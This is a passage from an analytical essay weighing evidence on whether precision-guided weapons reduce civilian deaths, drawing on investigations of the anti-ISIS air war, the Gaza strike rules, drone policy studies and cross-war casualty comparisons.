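The most detailed figures for air strikes come from Khan's New York Times investigation, published in December 2021 and reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, the newspaper obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan's team visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. At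 35 of the credible ones, it found both the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike.

| Cause | Share of credible cases, military files | Share of casualties, military files | Share of incidents, sites visited | Share of casualties, sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took civilians for fighters | 4% | Not given | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Failed to detect civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
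| Secondary explosions | Not given | Nearly a third | Not given | Half |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half | 10% | Not given | Not given |

The shares overlap because one strike can involve several faults. The sites were not a random sample, and a single very deadly strike can greatly change the casualty shares. Still, the gap between the two sets of figures for misidentification is large. The military recorded misidentification in 4 percent of its 216 credible cases, or about nine strikes. If the reporters' 17 percent refers to the 60 credible incidents whose sites they visited, they found about ten, which is about as many as the military recorded in all 216 cases.

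The military's method of review accounts for much of the gap. In all 1,311 assessments, its investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Otherwise they mostly watched video. A reviewer can see a man with a cart walk into view after the missile has left the aircraft, and accidents of this kind make up more than half of the credible cases. But video gives little help in deciding whether a dead man was a fighter. Lewis and a colleague had written in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 military study that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

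The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. In July 2016 American special forces bombed what they thought were three ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, and reported 85 fighters killed. Survivors told Khan that about 200 villagers had been sheltering there in four houses, away from the fighting, and that no fighters were nearby. She documented more than 120 civilian deaths, while the military acknowledged between 7 and 24. Khan counts Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but it was equally a misidentification, because the attackers had seen people there and believed they were fighters.

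Attackers often checked only briefly for civilians, and analysts sometimes declared an area free of them after a scan as short as 11 seconds. Cameras missed people under awnings and trees, and families sleeping through the day during Ramadan. Some officers also assumed that residents would leave their houses when they heard aircraft, but neighbours usually gathered in one house for safety. In March 2016, analysts looking at a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul saw ten children playing beside it. They judged that the children were passing through and planned the strike for night. One person at the review meeting objected that, given local customs, the children probably lived there. The strike went ahead, and photographs of dead children soon appeared online.

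### The building next door

The distance at which a well-aimed bomb's blast does harm depends mainly on how much explosive it carries and, as a rule of thumb, grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. If a 2,000-pound bomb carries four times the explosive of a 500-pound one, its blast reaches about 1.6 times as far and covers about 2.5 times the area. The standard 500-pound bomb of the Second World War killed people or wrecked equipment within 60 to 90 feet. By the same scaling, a 2,000-pound bomb would do so within about 95 to 140 feet (29 to 43 metres), which on many city streets takes in several neighbouring houses. This is only a rough guide, because fragments can fly farther, and a wall may stop the blast or fall on the people behind it. Improving the bomb's CEP from ten metres to one does little to protect a family 15 metres from the target.

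The US military tries to predict this harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. People who had served in military operations described the steps in an article for Just Security, a website on law and security. Planners draw a circle around the aiming point, based on the weapon they plan to use, and look for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they change the attack. They can move the aiming point, delay the fuze so that the bomb explodes indoors and the walls absorb some of the force, or approach from a direction that throws fragments away from the neighbours. If civilians remain in the circle, the planners use population density, the strength of the buildings and the time of day to estimate how many the strike may kill or injure. This number helps determine who may approve the strike.

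In June 2015 American planners used the procedure on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, which the Dutch air force was to bomb. The Dutch would fly only if the estimate was zero. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to get an acceptable result, and that this was standard practice. Planners usually did this by choosing weapons with a smaller blast. The final estimate was zero, and the file listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern.

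The bombs set off the explosives in the factory, and the blast destroyed 111 buildings and killed as many as 70 civilians. Many of the victims were from displaced families who had moved into empty houses in the industrial district without the planners' knowledge. The estimate had covered the bombs that the aircraft would drop. Officers were supposed to consider separately the danger of secondary explosions, in which a strike sets off something already at the target. At the sites that Khan's team visited, at least half of the strikes with secondary explosions had hit places where the military could have predicted the explosions.

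### The military's reply

The military and its defenders say that armed forces have become much better at finding and sparing civilians, and that critics notice the strikes that went wrong but not those that officers called off. They also say that opponents hide among civilians, sometimes to get them killed.

There is good evidence of improvement. Lewis reports that civilian casualties caused by international forces in Afghanistan fell after 2009, with no apparent harm to their missions. According to the United States Institute of Peace, these forces caused 39 percent of civilian deaths there in 2008 and 9 percent in 2012. This share would also fall if insurgents killed more people, so Lewis's finding is the stronger evidence. Forces have also held back to spare civilians. Long describes a ground commander in Afghanistan who had a known bomb-layer in his sights but let him go after the controller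 advising him warned that a strike would probably hurt civilians. In Mosul, a crew twice aborted its attack on an ISIS mortar because civilians had walked into view, then killed a man with a cart on the third attempt.

But Lewis credits the Afghan progress mainly to commanders' guidance, training and the tracking of incidents, which did less to improve the data behind target lists. After Belgrade, intelligence agencies set up procedures for urgent database updates and promised to report whenever an embassy moved. In March 2017 American officers approved strikes on two supposed ISIS headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, each based on a single report that was months old. The strikes killed ten civilians. In the same batch, the officers approved a strike on a nearby "weapons factory" using intelligence that was 10 and 28 months old and described a former bakery. Outdated intelligence came up again in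 the preliminary inquiry into the 2026 school strike at Minab. The Just Security article also cautions that many of the safeguards it describes come from counter-insurgency and would be unworkable against an opponent of similar strength.

The argument about hiding doesn't apply to Belgrade, where the embassy had stood openly at its new address since 1996. In Kabul, the attackers were right to expect that a bomber would look like anyone else, which made their task harder, but the man they killed was not hiding a fighter or being used as cover by one. The argument is stronger for Iraq in 2003, whose forces did use human shields and put equipment in protected places, as Lewis notes.

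The argument that the defender is to blame for civilian deaths is strongest for Amiriyah. The US government said that Saddam Hussein's regime had put civilians in the shelter to protect its command equipment or to cause deaths for propaganda, and a former resident of the neighbourhood supported this in an account to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Under the law of war, as Middle East Watch acknowledged, a government that shields a military target with civilians bears the primary responsibility for their deaths. But attackers must still weigh those deaths against the military gain, which the US could not do at Amiriyah because it did not know the civilians were there.

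The same problem arose in March 2017, when American aircraft attacked two ISIS snipers on a roof in the al-Jadida district of Mosul. The bomb set off explosives inside the building, which collapsed and killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. Military investigators concluded that ISIS had planted the explosives and drawn fire on purpose, and they coined the term "CIVCAS entrapment" for this tactic, using the military abbreviation for civilian casualties. They may have been right about the trap. They also found that the officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were there and could not have predicted it. But the coalition and its Iraqi partners had been advising people in the city to shelter at home.

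## How strike numbers and strike rules change the toll

In the worked example of an invented air force, better weapons cut the toll from 170 to 143 civilian deaths per 100 strikes. If its commanders then order 200 strikes instead of 100, they kill 286 civilians, 68 percent more than in 100 strikes with the old weapons, even though each strike kills fewer on average.

Commanders might double their strikes for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as a bigger war, but a better weapon can also cause the increase.

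### How a better weapon leads to more strikes

Officers expect a strike to kill fewer civilians when the bomb is more accurate or has a smaller blast, so targets that used to exceed the limit in their strike rules now fall under it.

Suppose an enemy has 100 military targets in open country and 100 in a town. The old bomb would kill an average of one civilian at each rural target and eight at each town target. The rules allow at most five expected civilian deaths per strike, so officers attack only the rural targets, and 100 civilians die. Engineers then build a bomb that kills half as many civilians at each target. The expected toll at each town target drops to four, which the rules allow, so officers attack all 200 targets. The rural strikes kill 50 civilians and the town strikes kill 400, raising the total from 100 to 450 under the same rules.

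This happens because the limit applies to each strike separately. If the rules had instead capped deaths at 100 for the whole campaign, officers with the new bomb could have attacked every rural target and 12 of those in the town, and civilians would have been no worse off than before.

The extra targets are also likely to be worse. Officers usually attack the most valuable and best understood targets first, so further down the list they reach people and buildings that analysts know less about. Suppose that in the second hundred strikes the share of misidentified targets doubles, from one hit in ten to one in five, and bystander deaths per correct target double from one to two. Those strikes then kill 257 people, and the air force's total is 400 instead of 286.

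Strikes get easier to approve with repetition. In April 2016 Colonel Steve Warren, a US military spokesman in Baghdad, said that in the war against ISIS, senior headquarters would repeatedly see the same type of target, such as oil trucks, and eventually tell the officers below, "You don't need to show us that anymore" (Military Times, *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq*, 2016).

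The enemy also adapts. Amos Fox, a doctoral researcher at the University of Reading, quotes the lawyer Michael Schmitt's warning that when only one side has precise weapons, the other may resort to tactics that break the laws of war. Fighters who cannot survive in the open move in among civilians, so each strike on a correctly identified target kills more bystanders.

Better weapons can make a war possible. The National Interest's *America's Ultimate Weapon of War* (2014) argues that if the only weapons available had caused enormous civilian casualties, NATO would probably not have intervened in Kosovo, and the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia might not have happened. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) reports that President Obama authorised drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of his predecessor, one every 5.4 days on average.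 They call this a moral hazard, because the drones exposed no American crews to danger and so removed a reason to hold back. Obama later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

### The war against Islamic State

In January 2016, CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, publicised an official's statement that its air campaign against ISIS was the most precise in history (CENTCOM 2016). By then, the coalition had dropped almost 35,000 guided weapons.

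Its commanders were already changing who could approve a strike. Until late 2015, nearly every strike that might endanger civilians needed approval from a four-star general in Florida. The Pentagon then passed much of that authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war from the region, and to officers below him. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) cites defence officials who described a sliding scale of permitted civilian deaths, based on the target's value and location. In the areas of heaviest fighting the limit could reach 10, a senior official said in a report carried by i360Gov. The air commander, Charles Brown, pressed to bomb banks and oil transport and to let colonels approve strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). Pilots dropped a record number of bombs in November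 2015.

Warren insisted that the change "does not translate to more civilian casualties". The official figures gave him some reason to think so, since the Defense Department had acknowledged only 26 civilian deaths after more than 40,000 bombs, about one for every 1,500. Outside experts thought the real number was far higher. Officers who believed the official figure would have seen little danger in approving more strikes at lower ranks, so undercounting the dead probably encouraged the expansion.

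The military went further on 26 December 2016, when the battle for Mosul had slowed and Iraqi troops were taking heavy losses. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, moved advisers closer to the front and let some of them call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, the command post that normally reviewed requests. A spokesman said this kept "a very high level of precision" while speeding up support (CFJC Today, *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq*, 2017).

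The best-known figures for what followed come from the monitoring group Airwars, which counts deaths mainly from local reports. The original report is by Haddad, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Airwars annual assessment 2017*. They count 7,779 coalition air and artillery strikes in 2016 and 11,573 in 2017, a rise of 49 percent. Their minimum estimate of civilian deaths rose from 1,243 to 3,923, or by 215 percent. They also give each country's change in strikes, from which it is possible to work out the rates:

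| | Strikes, 2016 | Strikes, 2017 | Minimum deaths, 2016 | Minimum deaths, 2017 | Deaths per 100 strikes, 2016 | Deaths per 100 strikes, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 4,650 | 3,348 | 602 | 1,128 | 13 | 34 |
| Syria | about 3,150 | 8,225 | 641 | 2,786 | 20 | 34 |
| Both | 7,779 | 11,573 | 1,243 | 3,923 | 16 | 34 |

The coalition carried out more strikes in 2017 than in 2016, but that explains only part of the rise in civilian deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as in 2016, the coalition would have killed about 1,850 in 2017, roughly 600 more than the year before. The other 2,070 deaths came from the higher toll per strike. In Iraq, the coalition carried out 28 percent fewer strikes but killed 87 percent more civilians.

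Two battles account for just over half the deaths in 2017 and about three-quarters of the increase from 2016. Haddad and colleagues attribute at least 626 deaths to the coalition in West Mosul between February and July, and more than 1,450 in Raqqa from June to October. (PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) later raised the Raqqa figure to at least 1,600.) The other deaths in 2017 still outnumbered the 2016 total by almost half. Mosul's true share could be much larger, because the figures leave out between 4,514 and 6,989 deaths in Iraq that more than one side may have caused.

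It is unclear whether the new strike rules raised the toll or only the move into cities did. Haddad and colleagues suspected that the Trump administration had weakened protections for civilians. But the Obama administration had approved the December changes, as The Washington Times (2017) noted, and American commanders denied that these caused the deaths in Mosul. The military gave inconsistent accounts of what had changed. One spokesman said the rules had not been loosened, while another confirmed that they had been adjusted, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*.

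Permission to bypass strike cells can't explain the deadliest strike that the coalition admitted, in Mosul's al-Jadida district in March 2017. The inquiry summary published by CENTCOM shows that the request went through a strike cell in Erbil. The seniority of the person who held authority inside the cell may still have mattered. Until December 2016, certain strikes had needed Townsend's own approval, according to The Cipher Brief, which also quotes the Defense Department's legal manual on why seniority helps. Senior commanders usually understand the wider military situation better and have more resources for extra precautions.

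Crowded cities explain only part of the toll. Civilian deaths in Syria reached a new peak of at least 314 in March 2017. Almost all of them were in Raqqa province, where the fighting was still in villages and small towns and did not enter the city until June. In May the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, announced a change from "attrition" to "annihilation" tactics, in which forces would surround ISIS fighters and kill them where they were so that they could not escape to fight elsewhere. He said the rules of engagement stayed the same.

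The research organisation RAND concluded that encircling Raqqa had made it impossible for people to leave, and that relying on air strikes with few American ground troops had made it hard to learn where civilians were sheltering, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). These choices about how to fight the battle could raise the toll even if officers approved every strike exactly as before.

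### Fox's precision paradox

Fox has a different explanation for why precise campaigns become so destructive, which he calls the "precision paradox". He writes it as a sum of four parts, but it is better read as a chain:

1. An accurate strike is not necessarily an effective one.
2. An accurate strike that is ineffective fails to achieve what the attacker wanted.
3. The attacker therefore strikes again, or sends in ground troops.
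4. Each further attack kills more civilians and destroys more buildings.

The first two steps say nearly the same thing. The paradox does not arise, Fox adds, when the first strike succeeds.

Fox's examples make the chain plausible. On 4 April 2003 American aircraft dropped two satellite-guided bombs on the home of Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", who survived. American forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqis that spring, missed all of them, and killed more than 100 bystanders. In Mosul, ISIS fighters dug tunnels between buildings. When a bomb hit one building, the survivors moved to another, and coalition officers began looking for them again. The US Army's study of the battle concluded that destroying buildings did not do comparable damage to the fighters inside. Coalition aircraft also carried out what Fox calls "morale strikes", hitting unimportant objects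 to encourage Iraqi troops to advance.

All this is further evidence against the promise of one bomb per target. Fox goes further and claims that precise and unguided campaigns do comparable damage, but he admits he has no data to support this. Most figures on strikes are secret or were never collected, and nobody can rerun Mosul with unguided bombs to compare the results.

A rough calculation shows how much his stronger claim requires. Suppose that 60 percent of hits achieve their purpose, and that the air force repeats a strike until one does. With the old weapons, which miss half the time, it needs 3.3 strikes per target on average and kills about 5.7 civilians. With the new ones it needs 1.75 strikes and kills about 2.5. That is more than the 1.4 an optimist would expect from a single strike, but less than half the old toll, because the old weapons also require repeat strikes, both when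 they miss and when they hit a building the fighter has left. The new weapons would do as much harm as the old only if the share of their hits that achieved their purpose fell to about 27 percent. That might happen if officers used them against more elusive people, or in places where they would never have risked the old bombs, but then the added harm would come from the choice of targets.

Fox's use of casualty figures is also shaky. He writes that several organisations put civilian deaths in Mosul at 10,000 to 11,000 and that many of those organisations blame coalition and Iraqi strikes for the total. Haddad and colleagues write that the Associated Press counted 9,000 to 11,000 deaths and attributed "at least a third" to those strikes. Fox concedes elsewhere that no one can establish from public sources who killed whom.

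He also asserts that precise weapons have never brought a war to a timely end. The National Interest gives them more credit, including for a quicker Gulf War in 1991 and for the fall of the Taliban government within months in 2001. Whether the Taliban example counts depends on how the end of a war is defined, since American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan 20 years later.

### Governments that want civilians to suffer

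Fox assumes that the attacker would rather not kill civilians. Bales and Mutschler (2026) drop that assumption in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*. They argue that precision makes a government better at whatever it is trying to do, and that restraint comes from politics. Democratic leaders have to fear elections, courts and a free press, while autocrats can hide civilian deaths or justify them.

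Bales and Mutschler open with the example of a Russian cruise missile that destroys an electricity substation in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv and leaves the surrounding apartment blocks standing. By the usual measure this is an excellent strike. But the people in the apartments lose their heat, light and water, which Bales and Mutschler take to be the strike's purpose.

In Yemen, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. By one count, over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, hospitals and fishing boats, and investigators could not identify the target of another 39 percent. Among raids with a known target, more than half hit civilian sites. Bales and Mutschler think the Saudis and Emiratis would have thought it wasteful to carpet-bomb most of these places with unguided weapons. Precise weapons made it practical to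 destroy a single well or water plant. They also note that the civilian sites all lay in areas held by the Houthis, the movement the two governments were fighting. That is weak evidence of intent, since an air force bombs mostly where its enemy is, but the repeated attacks on farms and wells are stronger evidence.

The same two air forces also flew in the American-led coalition against ISIS in Syria. There they depended on American intelligence, targeting rules and operational control, and they kept more closely to military targets. The comparison is a useful one because the air forces stayed the same while the people setting the rules changed. (The wars also differed, and so did the two governments' aims in them.)

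Gaza is a harder case for Bales and Mutschler because Israel is a democracy. They answer that its democracy has been weakening, and note that V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, downgraded Israel from a liberal democracy to an electoral one. They suggest that eroded checks on the government made civilian deaths matter less politically, and say this "sharpens" their argument.

Within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). Other reports have given lower numbers, such as 15. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had usually been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. Benjamin Netanyahu was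 prime minister in several of those wars too. A senior officer told the newspaper that Israel's military leaders had changed the rules because they thought the country's existence was at stake. Fear after an attack explains a change made within hours better than a slow decline in institutions does, though the decline might help explain why political leaders tolerated the results for so long.

The Second World War is a larger problem for the theory. Britain and the United States were both democracies when the RAF made the morale of German civilians its main target and LeMay's bombers burned Tokyo.

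Gaza shows what strike rules alone can change. Israeli crews had the same aircraft and bombs on 8 October as on 6 October, though software was also producing targets faster than analysts had before. Officers could now bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas previously they had to catch them alone outside. Many of the new targets had "lower military significance" (New York Times, quoted by Political Wire). The military also removed its limit on how many civilians a day's strikes could endanger, and it knowingly approved a few strikes that each put as many as 100 at risk, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. A daily limit of that kind stops a longer target list from raising the total. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, Airwars' summary of data used in the Times investigation, lists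 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

### When stricter rules lowered deaths

If looser rules can raise the toll with no change in weapons, stricter rules should be able to lower it, and two American cases suggest they did.

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses to a few prescribed circumstances. His command also proposed an award for "courageous restraint", to honour soldiers who took extra risk to avoid harming civilians. Civilian casualties then fell, which Lewis credits partly to commanders' guidance. New technology is an unlikely cause, because Geographical Imaginations notes that American forces used armed drones much more often in the year after McChrystal's measures, and Lewis found that drone strikes were more likely to harm civilians than strikes by crewed aircraft.

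It's hard to say how much of the fall the limits on air strikes caused, because tens of thousands of additional American troops arrived at about the same time, and the military was also training units and tracking casualties more carefully. Accounts also differ on how the limits affected the forces. Lewis saw no apparent harm to their missions. Raman and colleagues, citing work by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, write that McChrystal's initiative failed soon after it began because it saved more civilians but led to more American casualties. Both could be right, since a unit can complete its mission and lose more soldiers doing it.

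Before May 2013, American drone operators in Pakistan worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty", and some attacked people merely for behaving as militants were thought to behave. That month Obama announced a stricter policy, which allowed a strike only if the target posed a continuing imminent threat, capture was infeasible, and officials had "near certainty" that they had identified the right person and that no civilian would die.

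Raman, Lushenko and Kreps tested whether the policy itself reduced deaths. They added up the deaths for each month using drone strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. They then used regression discontinuity, a method in which researchers fit one trend line to the months before a policy starts and another to the months after, and measure the gap between the lines at the starting date. If nothing else that affects deaths changed suddenly at that date, the gap is the effect of the policy.

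Former officials told them that the new standard had come into use well before the speech, so they set the date at July 2011. They estimate that it prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike, and that the share of the dead whom reports described as militants rose by about 20 percentage points. They also simulated the later strikes using death tolls drawn at random from earlier strikes under Obama, and concluded that the policy had saved 320 lives. Average civilian deaths per strike also fell. Before July 2011, 263 strikes killed 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike. Afterwards, 167 strikes killed 90, or 0.5 per strike. At the earlier rate, those 167 strikes would have killed about 385.

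Monthly deaths fell from 11.9 to 1.7, partly because strikes fell from about 5.2 a month to 3.2. With deaths per strike unchanged, that drop would have lowered monthly deaths only to about 7.3. The rest of the fall came from fewer deaths per strike.

The study has several weaknesses:

- **The date.** Nobody outside the government knows exactly when the standard took effect. Raman and colleagues relied on interviews and on a statistical search for the point where the series broke most sharply, then tested for a break at that point. This makes a chance drop look more significant than it is.
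- **The strength of the result.** On their most cautious test, a monthly drop this large would appear about 7 percent of the time even if the policy had done nothing. When they widened the window to four years on each side, that rose to 14 percent. Researchers usually want less than 5.
- **No break in individual strikes.** They found no sudden change when they examined strikes one by one, which is awkward for a standard that officials were supposed to apply to every strike.
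- **Other explanations.** The CIA and the military had already killed many senior militants, and the survivors may have changed how they moved. Drones were improving too. The researchers had no comparable country without the policy to check against.
- **Untidy data.** The text gives 351 strikes, but the summary figures add up to 430.

Still, the fall in civilian deaths was large and sudden, which gradual improvements in drones would not easily explain. Stricter standards probably saved many lives, though the evidence can't support a figure as exact as 320. Neither the Afghan limits nor the near-certainty standard required a new weapon.

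Some airmen think such rules also cause harm. Lambeth (2021), in *Airpower Against the Islamic State*, calls the early restrictions on bombing ISIS "excessively stringent" and argues that the United States mistook an emerging state for an insurgency. If tighter rules prolong a war, civilians spend longer living under a group like ISIS. This argument repeats the short-war promise and is just as hard to test.

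### Would the same wars have been fought with worse weapons?

The best defence of guided weapons is that governments would have fought many of the same wars anyway, and would have killed more people with unguided bombs.

The disagreement is over how many strikes the invented air force would have carried out without the new weapons. Its 200 strikes with them kill 286 civilians. If it would have carried out 200 strikes anyway, the old weapons would have killed 340, so the new ones saved 54 lives. If it would have stopped at 100, the old weapons would have killed 170, so the new ones led to 116 more deaths. The new weapons reduce the toll only if the air force would have carried out more than 168 strikes without them.

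The defence is strong for Mosul. ISIS held a city that once had about two million inhabitants, and the Iraqi government was going to retake it with whatever weapons it had. Unguided bombs and more artillery would very probably have killed more people. The defence is weaker for the drone campaign in Pakistan, because without drones the United States would probably have left most of those militants alone or sent troops on a few raids. Kosovo falls in between. Without precise weapons, NATO might have stayed out, which would have spared the roughly 500 civilians its bombing killed but left Serbian forces free to keep killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians.

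The alternative was also sometimes ground troops rather than a worse bomb. At Raqqa the United States could have sent its own infantry, and RAND thought that soldiers who could talk to residents would have helped to protect them. More Americans would probably have died. Fox quotes RAND's judgement that, by using so few of its own troops, the United States "effectively shifted risk" from its soldiers to the civilians of Raqqa.

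## What casualty studies of guided weapons found

Researchers cannot observe how many civilians would have died in the same war without guided weapons, so most compare different wars. Phillip Meilinger, a historian and retired US Air Force colonel, has made the strongest case that guided weapons spared civilians. In *Airpower and Collateral Damage* (2013), he compares deaths from air attack over a century of wars and finds a steep drop after Vietnam.

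For Vietnam, he starts from the political scientist Guenter Lewy's total of 587,000 civilian deaths. American bombing killed about 65,000 of these people in the North, and another 483,000 died in the fighting in the South. Hospital records there blamed shelling or bombing for a third of civilian injuries. Meilinger assumes that bombing caused half of that third, and that deaths followed the same pattern as injuries, which adds about 81,000. His total is 146,000 deaths from the air, a quarter of the whole. (He admits that these are big assumptions.)

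Meilinger's figures for later wars are far lower. Estimates of deaths in the 1991 Gulf War run from under 1,000 to Greenpeace's 5,000. Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president, put the deaths from NATO's bombing in Bosnia at 25, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 in the Kosovo campaign of 1999. The guided share of weapons rose from about 7 percent in 1991 to 35 percent in Kosovo, 56 percent in Afghanistan and 70 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Meilinger attributes the drop in deaths mainly to this change.

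The drop in civilian deaths is real, but the totals also depend on how much bombing there was. NATO released 6,303 tons of weapons over Yugoslavia in 1999 and killed about 8 civilians per 100 tons. The Allies dropped 632,100 tons on Germany in 1943 and the second half of 1944 alone. If those bombs had caused all 305,000 deaths in the Strategic Bombing Survey's minimum estimate, they would have killed 48 people per 100 tons. Germany suffered about 610 times as many deaths as Yugoslavia, but from at least 100 times the tonnage, so on these figures each ton dropped on Germany was at most six times as deadly.

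This comparison is a little unfair to guided weapons, because their accuracy is part of the reason NATO needed so few tons. Even Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, who has persistently criticized the idea of precision warfare, accepts that destroying a target may now take 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era (Conetta 2017, note on blast effects).

Meilinger also argues that air attack kills fewer civilians than other ways of fighting. He cites the historian Gil Elliot's estimate that weapons killed 46 million civilians in the wars of the twentieth century, fewer than 2 million of them by air attack. But air attack's share of the deaths falls whenever more people are killed in other ways. The siege of Leningrad killed over a million people, but that does not make the fire raid on Tokyo any less deadly. His comparison with a single ground battle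 is more useful. In Mogadishu in October 1993, American soldiers lost 18 men and killed between 500 and 1,000 Somali civilians in about a day, at least as many as NATO's aircraft killed in 78 days over Yugoslavia.

### Deaths per bomb

A rate allows a fairer comparison than a total if the denominator is right. Meilinger reports in *Sanctuary from Above* that coalition aircraft flew 5,342 strikes with major weapons in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, and that 35 of them, about 0.7 percent, harmed civilians. All but two of the 35 supported ground troops under fire, when officers had no time for the usual checks.

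However, 5,342 seems to be the number of bombs, not strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Airpower Kills Civilians* gives 1,770 bombs for 2006 and 3,572 for 2007, which add up to 5,342. An aircraft can drop several bombs in one strike, so there were probably fewer strikes, and a larger share of them harmed civilians. The magazine also cites Human Rights Watch's count of Afghan civilians killed in air attacks, 116 in 2006 and 321 in 2007, or 8.2 deaths for every 100 bombs. If all 437 people died in Meilinger's 35 strikes, those strikes killed an average of about 12 people each.

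Conetta (2002), in *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War*, estimated that the bombing of Afghanistan in 2001 killed more civilians per bomb than the bombing of Kosovo, probably two or three times as many. *Disappearing the Dead* (Conetta 2004) gives the number of weapons that aircraft used in Iraq in 2003.

| Campaign | Guided share | Civilian deaths | Source of the deaths | Denominator | Deaths per 100 weapons |
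|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 7% | Under 1,000 to 5,000 | Estimates collected by Meilinger | Over 200,000 bombs | Under 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Kosovo campaign, 1999 | 35% | About 500 | Human Rights Watch | 23,614 bombs and missiles | 2.1 |
| Afghanistan, October–December 2001 | 56% | 1,100 to 1,300 | Conetta | Bombs, through Conetta's ratio to Kosovo | About 4 to 6 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | 3,000 to 7,000 in six months, from all weapons | Estimates collected by Meilinger | 28,397 air-delivered weapons | No rate for air attack alone |
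| Afghanistan, 2006–07 | Not given | 437 | Human Rights Watch, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | 5,342 bombs | 8.2 |

The estimates for Iraq in 2003 don't give a rate of civilian deaths from air attacks because they combine those deaths with deaths from ground fire. Human Rights Watch thought ground fighting caused the vast majority of civilian deaths in the invasion.

Civilian deaths per bomb rose as the guided share rose, but this does not show that guided bombs are more dangerous to civilians, because fewer of them are needed to destroy a target. Suppose destroying a bridge takes either 50 unguided bombs, which kill five civilians in total, or one guided bomb, which kills one. The guided bomb kills ten times as many civilians per bomb but causes a fifth of the deaths. Deaths per bomb also depend on where the bombs fall, and most of those dropped in 1991 fell on Iraqi troops in the desert,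 far from any town.

Civilian deaths per target destroyed would be a better measure, but none of these counts provides it. The figures do contradict the hope that fewer civilians would die per bomb as air forces replaced unguided bombs with guided ones.

### Afghanistan and Kosovo

In late 2001, American newspapers described the Afghan campaign as "pinpoint bombing" and a "bulls-eye war". In *Operation Enduring Freedom*, Conetta (2002) found that bombing had killed more civilians in Afghanistan than in the Kosovo campaign, although American aircraft had dropped fewer bombs.

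The two tolls came from different methods, which weakens the comparison. Human Rights Watch had sent investigators to bomb sites in Yugoslavia, where they documented 90 incidents in which civilians died. The early counts for Afghanistan came from newspapers. American Journalism Review criticised two of these, one of 1,000 to 1,300 deaths by 1 January 2002 (almost the same range as Conetta's) and another of 3,767 by 6 December 2001. It objected that their compilers had relied on other people's reporting and had not separated careful reconstructions of a strike from second-hand reports. A refugee might speak of eight dead, and Taliban officials might raise that to 30 before a news agency put the story online.

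*A Dossier on Civilian Victims of United States' Aerial Bombing of Afghanistan*, a compilation of such press reports, shows how quickly the totals could grow. A Pakistani newspaper reported 37 dead on the first night, 7 October. By 10 October The Guardian reported 76, and by 15 October The Times of India mentioned more than 300.

Conetta's finding that bombs in Afghanistan killed civilians at two or three times the Kosovo rate depends on press reports that nobody had checked on the ground. The evidence is fairly good, however, that Afghanistan was no safer per bomb. Meilinger's lowest estimate for Afghanistan is 500 deaths through 2002, about the same as the Kosovo toll. If that estimate were right, the rate per bomb in the first months would still have been close to Kosovo's.

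Conetta attributes the difference to the aims of the two campaigns. NATO wanted Milosevic to give in, while American forces in Afghanistan set out to remove a government and hunt down its allies. He argues that air forces took on more ambitious goals as their weapons improved, and that these goals affect the civilian toll more than accuracy does.

His list of earlier wars supports his claim. The two sides in the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 fought mostly with unguided weapons, and much of the fighting took place in deserts. Each war killed more than 16,000 soldiers but fewer than 1,000 civilians. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, with its much more accurate weapons, killed several times as many civilians as either war.

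His broader comparison is less convincing. He writes that American operations killed roughly 50,000 people, including soldiers, between the Gulf War and early 2004, compared with about 2,000 in the 14 years before the Gulf War. But those 14 years began just after the Vietnam War, and the United States fought no large war during them.

### Iraqi deaths by type of weapon

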